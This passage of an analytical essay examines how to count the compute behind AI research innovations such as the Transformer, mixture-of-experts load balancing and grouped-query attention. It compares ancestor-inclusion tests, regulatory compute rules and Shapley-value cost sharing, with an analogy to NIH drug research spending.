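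The OpenAI figure has a different weakness. Epoch AI based its 2024 total of $5 billion on press reports of documents shown to investors that September, which included a forecast for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would be 8%. The broad conclusion that final runs are a small part of the spending still looks safe.

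Converting these shares of money into shares of operations could raise them considerably. For example, if OpenAI's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, 9.6% of the spending would be 17.5% of the FLOP. A company's research budget also covers many methods at once, including some that never reach a released model, so we can't tell from it how much was spent on any one method.

The $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the earlier research. Interconnects guesses that the pretraining experiments took two to four times the reported compute, which would make the final run a fifth to a third of the total. The guess excludes other projects that contributed to DeepSeek-V3, such as the reasoning model that DeepSeek used to generate training data. It is the informed opinion of someone who trains such models. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle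 on one recipe for Tülu 3.

| Project or company | What the share measures | Final runs as a share | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, whole project | GPU time | Under 4% | Over 25 |
| Moshi's language model (Helium) | GPU time | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| BLOOM, part of the project | Compute | 31% | 3.2 |
| OLMo, 2025 report | Environmental impact | About 67% | 1.5 |
| OLMo, 2026 report | Compute | 18% | 5.6 |
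| OpenAI | Spending | 9.6% | 10 |
| Z.ai | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |

Barnett's figure for the Transformer already includes the ablations, so it should be corrected by the ratio of all the compute the researchers used to the compute the paper reports, which is smaller than the ratio in the last column. Only two examples of that smaller ratio are available here, about 7 for Moshi and just over 10 for the physics paper. Multiplying 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by these ratios gives roughly 3 to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. I would not use this range as an estimate of the compute Google's researchers actually used on the Transformer in 2017.

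Two projects from other fields and a later decade are a weak basis for one, so 4.0 × 10¹⁹ should stay the main figure, with the range beside it to indicate how much may be missing.

### Where the innovation's own work ends

A workable rule for counting unreported work is to include everything the team ran from its first experiment to develop the idea until it published the idea. This includes abandoned designs, tuning, ablations, and any rival methods the team trained for comparison.

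It is harder to decide where an innovation's own compute starts than where it ends. The language model Helium took 14% of the compute in the Moshi project, and Kyutai trained it partly so that Moshi could start from its parameters. If the question is about Moshi as a product, Helium's compute is part of Moshi's own. If it is about the method of modelling speech directly, another language model might have served as well, so Helium is better treated as a predecessor. Either choice is defensible as long as Helium's compute is counted exactly once.

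Compute is easiest to undercount in established laboratories. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* suggests that Moshi's final share is low partly because Kyutai was new and had no previous projects to draw on, so the records include nearly all the exploration. A team with years of language-model research starts with code, settings and habits it developed in earlier projects, and for that reason alone the compute recorded for its new project will look smaller.

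The rule also excludes the training of later models that use the innovation. DeepSeek-V3 used multi-token prediction, but its training compute is excluded because DeepSeek ran that training to get a model. The result is still some of the best evidence that multi-token prediction works at scale, and people disagree about whether the compute behind such evidence should count toward the innovation.

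### Discovery and validation

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He and his colleagues call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps at large scale but helps little, or even does harm, at small scale. Their examples are the Transformer, mixture of experts, and multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share data.

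A critic can answer that all three came out of experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a 300,000th of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. The published figures largely support this. Vaswani and colleagues estimate 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a single run of the base Transformer and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the big one. They list an early mixture-of-experts translation system at 2.0 × 10¹⁹ for English–German and 1.2 × 10²⁰ for English–French, which is somewhat above the critic's figure. These runs were small even for their time. The system that used the most compute in the same table took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 50 times as much as the big Transformer.

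For multi-query attention, the evidence comes from Josephson's own group. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original 2019 experiments used the same English–German translation task, where the method scored 28.5 BLEU against 28.4 for standard attention. It also cut the decoder's time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The method's main benefit is faster inference, and a twelvefold gain was already visible in the first small experiments, even if few people cared about it until models got bigger.

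Sanderson and colleagues define compute-dependence by where an innovation's largest benefits appear, and they concede that researchers may often find such innovations in smaller experiments. They estimate that the Transformer saves a factor of 20 to 50 in compute, based on the translation results in the original Transformer paper. So the large gain that Josephson says requires big budgets was already visible in runs of 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

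Their own experiments don't settle much. They trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without each method, and measured the compute-equivalent gain, where a score below 1 means the method made training less efficient. At the smaller size, multi-query attention scored 0.67 and sparse attention (which lets each word attend to only some of the others) scored 0.52. At the larger size, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.96. The theory predicts this rise, but the scores don't show that either method helps. They also conflict with the losses reported with them. At the larger size, both methods finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to useful between 50 and 110 million parameters, which makes it look quite easy to discover on a small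 compute budget.

The gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also shrank as model size increased. Layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. With only two sizes, both tiny, it is hard to say whether the gain would keep shrinking in larger models.

Josephson has a stronger case on validation. The Transformer paper contains a small example. Its base model beat every earlier system on English–German translation, but on English–French it scored 38.1 BLEU, below the best earlier score of 41.29. Only the big model, which used about seven times the training compute by the paper's figures, beat that score, with 41.8. Mixture of experts is a larger example. Sanderson and colleagues say its most significant benefits appear in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times the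 compute of the early translation runs. Reaching that scale took further work on spreading the experts across many chips.

He also has a reasonable reply to the argument from small experiments, which is that the experiments researchers call small keep getting larger. Interconnects describes leading laboratories testing ideas on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on anywhere from the Chinchilla-recommended amount of text (about 20 tokens per parameter) to a trillion tokens. One such test uses between 1.2 × 10²⁰ and 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or between three and about a thousand times Barnett's total for the Transformer paper. These are the tests well-supplied researchers run, and they might manage with less compute by running several smaller models and extrapolating the trend.

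The three famous cases are also a biased sample. An advance that cuts compute by a factor of 20 is easy to detect in almost any experiment. One that cuts it by 10% or 20% can be hard to distinguish from random variation between runs, and finding it may take larger models or many repetitions. We can't infer from the Transformer that most of the 36 innovations in the catalogue took as little compute to discover.

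The claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop is therefore wrong for the best-known examples. The claim about validation is plausible, but it rests mostly on the history of which methods developers adopted for large models. A single figure for own compute hides this difference, so it would be better to report two figures. Discovery compute would cover everything the team ran up to the first result that showed a clear gain over the existing method. Validation compute would cover runs by anyone that tested whether the gain held at the scale where people wanted to use the method.

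For the Transformer, the two big models account for about half of the 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the 22-model count. On English–German they count as validation, because the base model had already beaten earlier models. On English–French the big model produced the first clear gain, so it counts as discovery. The catalogue already comes close to separating discovery from validation for fill-in-the-middle training, with one entry for the first paper and another for DeepSeek's later test. Most other entries include only the first paper's compute. Validation runs by a later laboratory should go on a separate line, with that laboratory's name and the date.

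## Deciding which earlier work to include

Barnett's total for the Transformer covers a single paper with 40 references, so the next step is to decide which earlier works count as ancestors. An earlier work might count because the new paper cites it, the new method uses it as a component, the researchers compared their system against it as a baseline, or the innovation was impossible without it. The choice of test makes a big difference for the Transformer. Part of that difference is easy to calculate because Vaswani and colleagues listed the training compute of several earlier translation systems next to their own.

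### The Transformer's predecessors

Citation is the easiest test to apply, but researchers cite work for many reasons. The Transformer paper cites a 1993 collection of parsed English and several sentence parsers that are relevant only to a side experiment. It also cites *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, a 2017 comparison by Britz and colleagues, for an observation about how two kinds of attention perform at larger sizes, but a citation test would add the compute for the whole comparison. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own organisation's work, and DeepSeek itself developed 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3.

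The baseline test picks out the systems in the paper's results table. These are the published training figures, in FLOP, for single models.

| System | Design | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Recurrent | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | Convolutional | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | Recurrent, with expert layers | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep-Att | Recurrent | Not given | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
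| Transformer (big) | Attention only | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

GNMT's English–French run used six times as much compute as a big Transformer. It also used more than all 22 translation models in the Transformer paper combined, which total 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the same counting method. On English–German, one GNMT run and one big Transformer run used about the same compute.

The four earlier systems add up to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about five times the Transformer paper's own total. Three of them also appear in the results as ensembles, groups of models that translate together, and each ensemble took about eight times the compute of its single model. With the ensembles in place of the single models, the sum is 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 32 times the paper's own total. (These sums are new arithmetic on the published figures.)

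Most of that compute went into rivals. The clearest case is ConvS2S, which came out only weeks before the Transformer and replaced recurrence with convolution, which applies the same small filter along the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues argued against this design because the number of operations it needs to relate two words grows with the distance between them, while the Transformer needs a constant number. They did try one piece of ConvS2S, a learned way of representing each word's position, which scored 25.7 BLEU on their development data against 25.8 for their own fixed formula. They kept the formula, so the Transformer could have had exactly the same parts if nobody had built ConvS2S. A later comparison, *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), also treats GNMT, ConvS2S and the Transformer as alternative architectures.

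The compute used to train a rival model counts only if the team trained that model itself, and it then counts as part of the innovation's own compute. One argument for the baseline test is that a team needs earlier scores to know it has succeeded. But one good baseline would have been enough, and the developers of ConvS2S trained it for their own reasons.

The mixture-of-experts system is also a rival here, since the 2017 Transformer contains no experts. It becomes an ancestor of later Transformers that do contain them, so whether a system counts as an ancestor depends on which innovation is being assessed. However, Noam Shazeer was first author of the mixture-of-experts paper and a co-author of the Transformer paper. He presumably brought some experience from one project to the other, which none of the four tests handles well.

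Under the component test, earlier work counts if part of it is in the new method or its training procedure. GNMT passes only in part. Vaswani and colleagues used its word-piece vocabulary for English–French. For both language pairs, they used its length penalty, a setting that stops the system from favouring translations that are too short. They used nothing else from GNMT. It is therefore natural to count earlier work by component, but compute figures nearly always cover a whole system or paper. Nobody has published how much of GNMT's 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP went toward showing that word-pieces work. Including all of it is too much and including none is probably too little, so a careful count would give totals with and without it.

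### Used or necessary

The necessity test is the hardest to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the earlier work. Sometimes the paper itself contains the answer. For English–German, the language pair on which the base Transformer first beat every earlier system, Vaswani and colleagues split words with byte-pair encoding instead of GNMT's word-pieces. So the Transformer may have needed some way of splitting words, but it didn't need GNMT's. When several methods would work, the compute required is that of the method that needs the least compute. Byte-pair encoding fits under the earlier example's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per project, so GNMT's absence would not have prevented the Transformer.

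Ablations provide similar evidence. Without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, the base Transformer lost 1.2 BLEU on the development data. Its lead on the English–German test was 0.94 over the best earlier ensemble and 1.27 over the best earlier single model. The comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but it suggests that the Transformer needed dropout to beat the ensembles and might have narrowly beaten the single models without it. Whether a technique was necessary therefore depends on what counts as success. Removing label smoothing, another training technique, lost only 0.5, less than either lead.

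| Earlier work | Component of the Transformer? | Baseline? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (2014) | Yes, in a modified form | No | Yes |
| Residual connections | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Byte-pair encoding | Yes, for English–German | No | Replaceable by word-pieces |
| Dropout | Yes | No | Depends on the standard of success |
| GNMT | Word-pieces and length penalty only | Yes | No |
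| ConvS2S | No | Yes | No |
| Mixture of experts | No | Yes | No |

The gap between what was used and what was necessary can be much larger than this. DeepSeek-V3 uses auxiliary-loss-free load balancing, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) developed in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* to address a common problem in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Without correction, the router may keep choosing the same experts, so the others learn little. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but the penalty also interferes with learning to predict text.

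Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty and gave each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when it chooses experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each batch of training data, the bias changes by

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, c̄ is the average over all experts, and u is a small step. An overloaded expert becomes slightly less likely to get the next token, and an underloaded one slightly more likely. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert's excess load fell from 52% above the average to 4%, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 7.97 to 7.92.

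For these experiments, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeekMoE, a design with many small experts and some that every token passes through. They chose it because it performed much better than the older GShard design. The formula needs only a set of experts and a router that picks the highest scores, not the features specific to DeepSeekMoE, and later researchers have described it in those general terms. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) states it for a generic router, and *MoE-CE* (2025) describes it for a model that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal.

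This kind of load balancing needs a mixture of experts, but it may not have needed DeepSeekMoE. Barnett lists the technique at 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP and DeepSeekMoE at 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP, so including DeepSeekMoE would make the total 44 times as large. The evidence that DeepSeekMoE was unnecessary isn't conclusive. The balancing rule can be written down for any router, but it might work less well on an older design, and the main experiments did not try one. DeepSeek may also have worked on the problem only because it was training models with so many experts.

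For most purposes, the component test is the best default. An outsider can apply it by reading the paper, and can exclude rivals without guessing about alternative histories. A regulator also needs the necessity test, because a cap blocks an innovation only if researchers could not have reached it without the missing ancestor. Where the two tests give totals that differ by a factor of 44, the count should include both.

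### How far back to go

A count of predecessor compute needs a cutoff because every component of an innovation builds on earlier work. The Transformer uses attention, the 2014 attention paper extended an earlier encoder–decoder network, and recurrent translation systems of that period relied on ideas from the 1990s.

Older work usually took much less compute, so the early generations often make little difference. Suppose that each innovation has one direct ancestor, two years older, and that compute per innovation grows 2.53-fold a year, as Barnett estimated. Each step back then involves 6.4 times less compute, and even an endless chain of ancestors would add only

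1/6.4 + 1/6.4² + 1/6.4³ + … ≈ 0.19

or 19% of the innovation's own compute. With three direct ancestors at each step, all different, the addition rises to 88%. With seven, the sum never settles. (This is an illustration, not an estimate.) In practice the branches soon meet in the same few works, which keeps the real total finite, but the example shows that the number of ancestors per step can matter more than the number of steps.

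The Transformer also shows that the average trend can mislead, since GNMT was less than a year older and took more compute. A sensible rule is to check every direct component, whatever its age, and then stop following a branch when everything beyond it would plausibly add less than, say, 5% to the total. That is well within the error of most estimates of own compute. For example, the experiments in the original 1997 LSTM paper, run on the computers of the time, could not have noticeably changed a total of 10²⁰ FLOP. If the total will be compared with a measured gain, the baseline for that gain is a firmer stopping point.

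It helps to record the result as a graph instead of a family tree. Each work is a single point, labelled with its compute, its date and the method of estimation. An arrow runs from each work to the later work that used it, with a note on which tests it passes and why. To get the total for an innovation, one follows the chosen arrows backwards and adds the compute of each point once.

A tree double-counts any ancestor that appears on several branches. Wang and colleagues trained Transformers with a byte-pair tokeniser and the DeepSeekMoE design, which is itself a Transformer. A tree would contain the Transformer twice, once directly and once through DeepSeekMoE. It would contain byte-pair encoding three times, once directly and once through each copy of the Transformer, which also used it. The error here is tiny next to DeepSeekMoE's 1.19 × 10²³ FLOP, but it could be serious if the repeated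 ancestor had used a lot of compute. The graph prevents double counting only within one innovation's total. It doesn't settle how to divide an ancestor's compute among the many innovations that share it.

The notes on the arrows are worth writing because someone who thinks GNMT should not be included can delete one arrow and get a new total without redoing the research.

### Inherited artefacts

Inherited artefacts should be listed separately, because anyone without a copy would have to repeat the computation that produced them or find a substitute.

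Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, shows how large that line can be. When a Transformer generates text, it loads stored data, called keys and values, for every attention head at every step. In multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, which lowers quality somewhat. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) proposed a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set.

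"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" built its main models from public checkpoints (saved parameters) of T5, a Google language model, rather than training them from scratch. It averaged the keys and values within each group of attention heads, then continued the original training on the same data for 5% of the original number of steps. The largest T5 model scored 47.2 on average across the paper's tasks and took 1.51 seconds per sample, while the grouped version scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds.

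Ainslie and colleagues report about 600 chip-days on Google's TPUv3 for the 5% of extra training. At the chip's peak speed of 123 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. This matches Barnett's entry for grouped-query attention, so his entry almost certainly leaves out the checkpoint's original training. If 5% of the steps took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, all of them took about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. With the checkpoint included, the total is 4.0 × 10²², or 21 times Barnett's figure. (The last two figures are new calculations, and they assume that a step took about the same compute before and after the conversion.)

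| Grouped-query attention | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Own compute | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Inherited T5 checkpoint | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Both | 4.0 × 10²² |

The idea itself may not have needed the checkpoint, since a team without one could have tried the method on a much smaller model. Ainslie and colleagues also mention that another researcher, Rabe, had developed grouped-query attention independently, which suggests that their route was not the only one. But they say they lacked the compute to train a comparable large model from scratch, so the checkpoint let them test the method at a scale they could not otherwise have reached. In the terms of the previous section, it was more important for validation than for discovery. The converted model performed reasonably well even before any extra training, so a team that already has a checkpoint can run a first test of the idea with very little compute.

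An engineer who wants to repeat the work needs no compute to obtain the checkpoint as long as it stays public, but a historian would count all the compute used to train it. A single total would hide this difference. It would also make grouped-query attention look like it took an unusually large amount of compute to develop, when most of that compute went into a general-purpose model that Google had trained for other reasons.

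### Rules for models that build on other models

People who want to regulate AI by compute face a similar problem, since a developer could stay under a threshold by starting from someone else's model. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and defines training compute using a "compute causal graph".

The graph for an AI output contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. Doubtful cases are included. The graph therefore covers the computation used to prepare the data, train the model and run it. If an input came from an AI model, the same definition applies to that input, and so on backwards until a human has "provided a significant change to the input". A model's training compute is all the computation in its graph.

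The compute for a fine-tuned model includes the original training as well as the fine-tuning, and the compute for a distilled model includes the training of its larger teacher model. But if researchers train several models and discard most of them by human judgment, the compute used to train the discarded models does not count.

Under this definition, the total for grouped-query attention would include all the compute used to train the T5 checkpoint. The Transformer's total would include nothing from GNMT, because its developers read about GNMT and then wrote something new. It would also exclude most of the Transformer paper's own experiments, because people looked at the 18 variants and decided what to keep. The graph for the big English–German model would therefore contain little beyond its final run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which makes Aguirre's total smaller than Barnett's own-compute figure,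 despite the recursion.

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on how the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, including how to count compute toward the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", 10²⁵ FLOP. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If training starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts. So does the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if some of the data is discarded. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

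Developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data or to train a teacher model for distillation. They can also leave out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers this point much more briefly. According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative.

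| Compute used for | Aguirre | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weights that training starts from | Include | Include | Include |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Include | Leave out | Not listed |
| Generating private synthetic data | Include | Include, with rejects | Not listed |
| Generating public synthetic data | Include | Leave out | Not listed |
| Models that researchers tried and rejected | Leave out | Leave out | Not listed |

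All of the rules require a developer who copies a large model's parameters to count the compute used to train that model. They differ when a developer trains a small model on the large model's answers, and the European Commission lets that developer leave out most of the large model's training compute. The Commission's approach is easier to follow, because a developer may not know how much compute went into someone else's model, but it also leaves a fairly obvious way around the threshold.

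Counting the original model's compute does not automatically make whoever modifies the model responsible for it. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Ainslie and colleagues' 5% would be well below that threshold.

These legal rules all apply to models. A regulator who wants to know how capable a model might be has good reason to ignore the papers its developers read. But when the aim is to measure the compute behind an idea, a rule that stops counting whenever a human learns something would exclude nearly all of the earlier research, because until recently ideas reached new work through people reading papers and thinking about them. The legal rules therefore help decide which inherited artefacts to count, but they cannot replace the component test.

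### When AI systems do the research

The human cut-off becomes harder to apply as AI systems take over parts of research. An early documented case is the automated search that produced EfficientNet. Under Aguirre's definition, all of the search's trials seem to count, because a program rather than a person discarded the unsuccessful ones. If a researcher had picked the same winner from the same results, the trials would not have counted.

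AI systems now do much more than search a list of designs that a person drew up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and describes some automation at every stage. It cites Alphabet's report that AI generates half of Google's new code, and a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Such predictions are close to the judgment about what to keep and discard that Aguirre's exception depends on.

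The figures for code overstate how often the cut-off fails, since a person may still choose the idea and interpret the results. But Chan and colleagues expect that people may move toward checking whether the AI system designed and ran the experiments properly. The cut-off would then depend on whether approving an experiment counts as a "significant change". If it does, approval removes any amount of earlier computation from the graph; otherwise, the graph may suddenly include the whole training of the AI system that proposed the idea.

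Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, processes a billion tokens while working on a new method. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a noticeable but manageable amount that is nearly twice Barnett's total for the Transformer. Training the model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 80,000 times the Transformer's total. If training is counted, two identical methods could therefore differ almost 100,000-fold in lineage compute depending on whether a person or a model suggested them.

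The European guidelines have a related gap. The exception covers lessons learnt by humans. Read literally, it would not cover exploratory experiments whose results only an AI system used to improve the next model, so their compute might count toward the threshold under the general rule. The Commission probably did not consider this case, and it says its list of exceptions may change as the technology does.

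For a lineage total, it seems best not to let the result depend on who had the idea. The tokens that AI researchers process during a project are part of the innovation's own compute, as are the training runs they launch. The AI researcher's own training is an inherited artefact and belongs on the separate line with the T5 checkpoint. It is fair to count this training but not a human researcher's education, because the education takes almost no FLOP, while the training is real computation that somebody needed the resources to run. Whether the training was *necessary* depends on whether people could have done the same work, which will become harder to judge if human researchers stop trying.

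Outsiders can't yet make this split with much confidence. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they distribute their compute, how their researchers spend their time, and how they divide research spending between capital and labour. These company-wide figures would show whether the AI researchers' own computation is still small compared with the experiments, but not how much compute went into a single method. For individual projects, the number of tokens processed would be more useful, and a laboratory that runs its own models could log it fairly easily.

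## Dividing the cost of work that many innovations share

A graph of ancestors shows which earlier work an innovation drew on, but not how much of that work's compute to count in the innovation's total. DeepSeek's auxiliary-loss-free load balancing is a good test case for different answers. Its developers tested it on DeepSeekMoE models, and DeepSeekMoE is a kind of Transformer, so the three innovations form a chain. In units of 10²¹ FLOP, Barnett's figures are 0.04 for the Transformer, 119 for DeepSeekMoE and 2.76 for load balancing. Using this chain means assuming that load balancing needed DeepSeekMoE, which is doubtful, and leaving out all the other ancestors, such as byte-pair encoding.

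### Three rules for one chain

Let cᵢ be the own compute of innovation i and Tᵢ its total. The simplest rule is own compute only:

Tᵢ = cᵢ

This rule requires no judgement about ancestors, and the totals for a complete set of innovations add up to the compute that researchers used. It also suits a regulator whose cap takes effect after the ancestors were published. But it makes a small addition to a very large project look as if it took little compute. Load balancing comes to 2.76, although its developers needed a mixture-of-experts model to develop it.

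Full inclusion charges each innovation the whole compute of every ancestor:

Tᵢ = cᵢ + Σ cₐ, summed over all ancestors a of i

Load balancing now comes to 121.8. A team would need about this much to start from before the Transformer and repeat all three projects at their original scale, so the rule suits an engineer with that starting point or a historian writing about a single innovation. It fails when someone adds the totals. The three totals sum to 240.9, rather than the 121.8 that researchers used, because the sum counts DeepSeekMoE twice and the Transformer three times.

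Equal sharing divides each piece of work among everything that needs it:

Tᵢ = cᵢ/nᵢ + Σ cₐ/nₐ, summed over the same ancestors

Here nₐ is the number of innovations in the catalogue that need a, counting a itself. Three innovations need the Transformer, two need DeepSeekMoE, and only load balancing needs load balancing. Its total is therefore

0.04/3 + 119/2 + 2.76/1 ≈ 62.3

(The totals in the table are new arithmetic on Barnett's figures, in units of 10²¹ FLOP.)

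| Rule | Transformer | DeepSeekMoE | Load balancing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own compute only | 0.04 | 119 | 2.76 | 121.8 |
| Full inclusion | 0.04 | 119.04 | 121.8 | 240.9 |
| Equal sharing | 0.013 | 59.5 | 62.3 | 121.8 |

Equal sharing is useful for comparing many innovations at once, or for comparing total research compute with total benefits. But nobody starting without Transformers could have reached load balancing with the 62.3 units that equal sharing assigns to it. A laboratory with 70 units would have run out partway through DeepSeekMoE, so a regulator should not compare equal shares with a cap.

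### The runway problem

Economists have studied the same kind of division for airports, where several airlines split the cost of a shared runway. Larger planes need a longer runway, and one long enough for the largest plane also serves all the others at no extra cost. In the research chain, the Transformer corresponds to the smallest plane, which needs only the first stretch of runway, and load balancing corresponds to the largest, which needs the full length.

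The usual answer is to split the cost of each stretch equally among the planes that need it. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, remarks that people often come up with this rule spontaneously when they first hear the problem. Number the n planes from smallest to largest, and let Rᵢ be the cost of the whole runway that plane i needs. Plane i then pays

R₁/n + (R₂ − R₁)/(n − 1) + … + (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)/(n − i + 1)

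With R₁ = 0.04, R₂ = 119.04 and R₃ = 121.8, this formula gives the equal-sharing row of the table.

*A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that a simple rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint cost. If participants arrive one at a time and each pays the extra cost their arrival causes, a participant's Shapley value is their average payment over every possible order of arrival.

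The chain has six possible orders. In three of them, load balancing arrives before DeepSeekMoE and is assigned nearly all the compute, about 121.8. In the other three it arrives later and is assigned only 2.76. The average is 62.3, the same as under equal sharing. The two methods agree because the first arrival that needs a given stretch is always assigned all of that stretch's compute. If n participants need the stretch, each is equally likely to arrive first, so each is assigned 1/n of its compute on average.

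The case for the Shapley value rests on the fairness conditions it meets. The shares add up to the whole cost. Participants who would add the same cost in every situation get equal shares, and anyone who never adds any cost gets a share of zero. Dividing two costs separately and adding each participant's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined cost. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees--Revisited*, proved that for runways, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets conditions of this kind.

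Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, extended the proof to branching networks, such as a ditch that supplies several farms. They also note that the result is stable, meaning no group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone. In the chain, the Transformer and DeepSeekMoE together are assigned 59.5, below the 119.04 they would be assigned if load balancing didn't exist.

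These conditions are attractive, but innovations, unlike planes sharing a runway, have a real order. The planes all use the runway over the same period, so it is reasonable to ignore which came first. For innovations, it makes little historical sense to average in cases where load balancing came before the Transformer. If we keep only the order that happened, each innovation is assigned just the compute it added, which amounts to counting own compute only. The Shapley argument therefore supports equal sharing only for someone who thinks the date of a discovery shouldn't affect its share.

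The choice of sharing formula also matters far less here than whether to share the ancestors' compute at all. Thomson describes several other formulas. One makes the payments as equal as possible without letting any group subsidise the rest, one makes them proportional to each participant's stand-alone cost, and one equalises what the participants save by sharing. In our new calculation for the chain, these formulas give load balancing between 60.9 and 62.3.

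In a real research lineage, one innovation can have several unrelated ancestors, so the lineage is neither a chain nor a tree. Equal sharing still gives the Shapley value as long as every innovation has a fixed list of ancestors. Each ancestor's compute is then a separate bill with a known set of users, and the condition about separate bills lets us divide them one at a time. Equal sharing no longer gives the Shapley value when ancestors can replace each other. If the Transformer could have used either byte-pair encoding or word-pieces, neither has a fixed set of users, and we have to work through the orders of arrival to find the Shapley value.

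### Totals that fall with every new user

The main defect of equal sharing is that a past innovation's total falls whenever someone new uses the innovation or its ancestors. When DeepSeekMoE came out in January 2024, its equal-sharing total within this chain was 119.02. By the end of August, after the load-balancing paper came out, the total had fallen to 59.5, although nobody had learned anything new about the original experiments. If a fourth innovation built on DeepSeekMoE, the total for load balancing would drop from 62.3 to 42.4. With enough further innovations building on DeepSeekMoE, the load-balancing total would approach 2.76, which is load balancing's own compute.

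An equal share depends partly on how popular the ancestors later became and on how many of their users the catalogue happens to include. Dividing the Transformer's compute by three is fine for a worked example, but far more than three innovations need the Transformer. Recent work has had little time to gain users, so its total looks large next to older work of the same size.

Freezing each total on the day of publication doesn't solve the problem, because the three totals would then be 0.04, 119.02 and 62.3, which sum to 181.3 instead of 121.8. Any rule that passes on compute from ancestors must either revise old totals or give totals that don't add up to the compute used. Suppose that the totals always add up and old totals never change. When a new innovation arrives, the sum must rise by that innovation's own compute, and only the new innovation's total can rise. That total must therefore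 equal its own compute, with nothing passed on from ancestors.

The best one can do in practice is probably to fix the catalogue and the date, and to publish both with the totals.

### Public research behind new drugs

Medical research has a similar problem, because many drugs build on the same earlier work. In *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on research behind 356 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019. They searched the medical literature for each drug and its biological target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, and linked the papers they found to NIH grants. They classed papers that mentioned the drug as applied research and papers that mentioned only the target as basic research.

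Several drugs can act on one target, so they share the basic research behind it. The researchers took an average of 2.85 drugs per target from an earlier catalogue of 1,467 products and 515 targets, and divided the cost of the basic research by that number.

| NIH spending per drug, $ million | Undivided | Shared among 2.85 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research on the target | 1,344.6 | 471.8 |
| Applied research on the drug | 51.8 | 51.8 |
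| Failed clinical trials | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Total | 1,471.8 | 599.0 |

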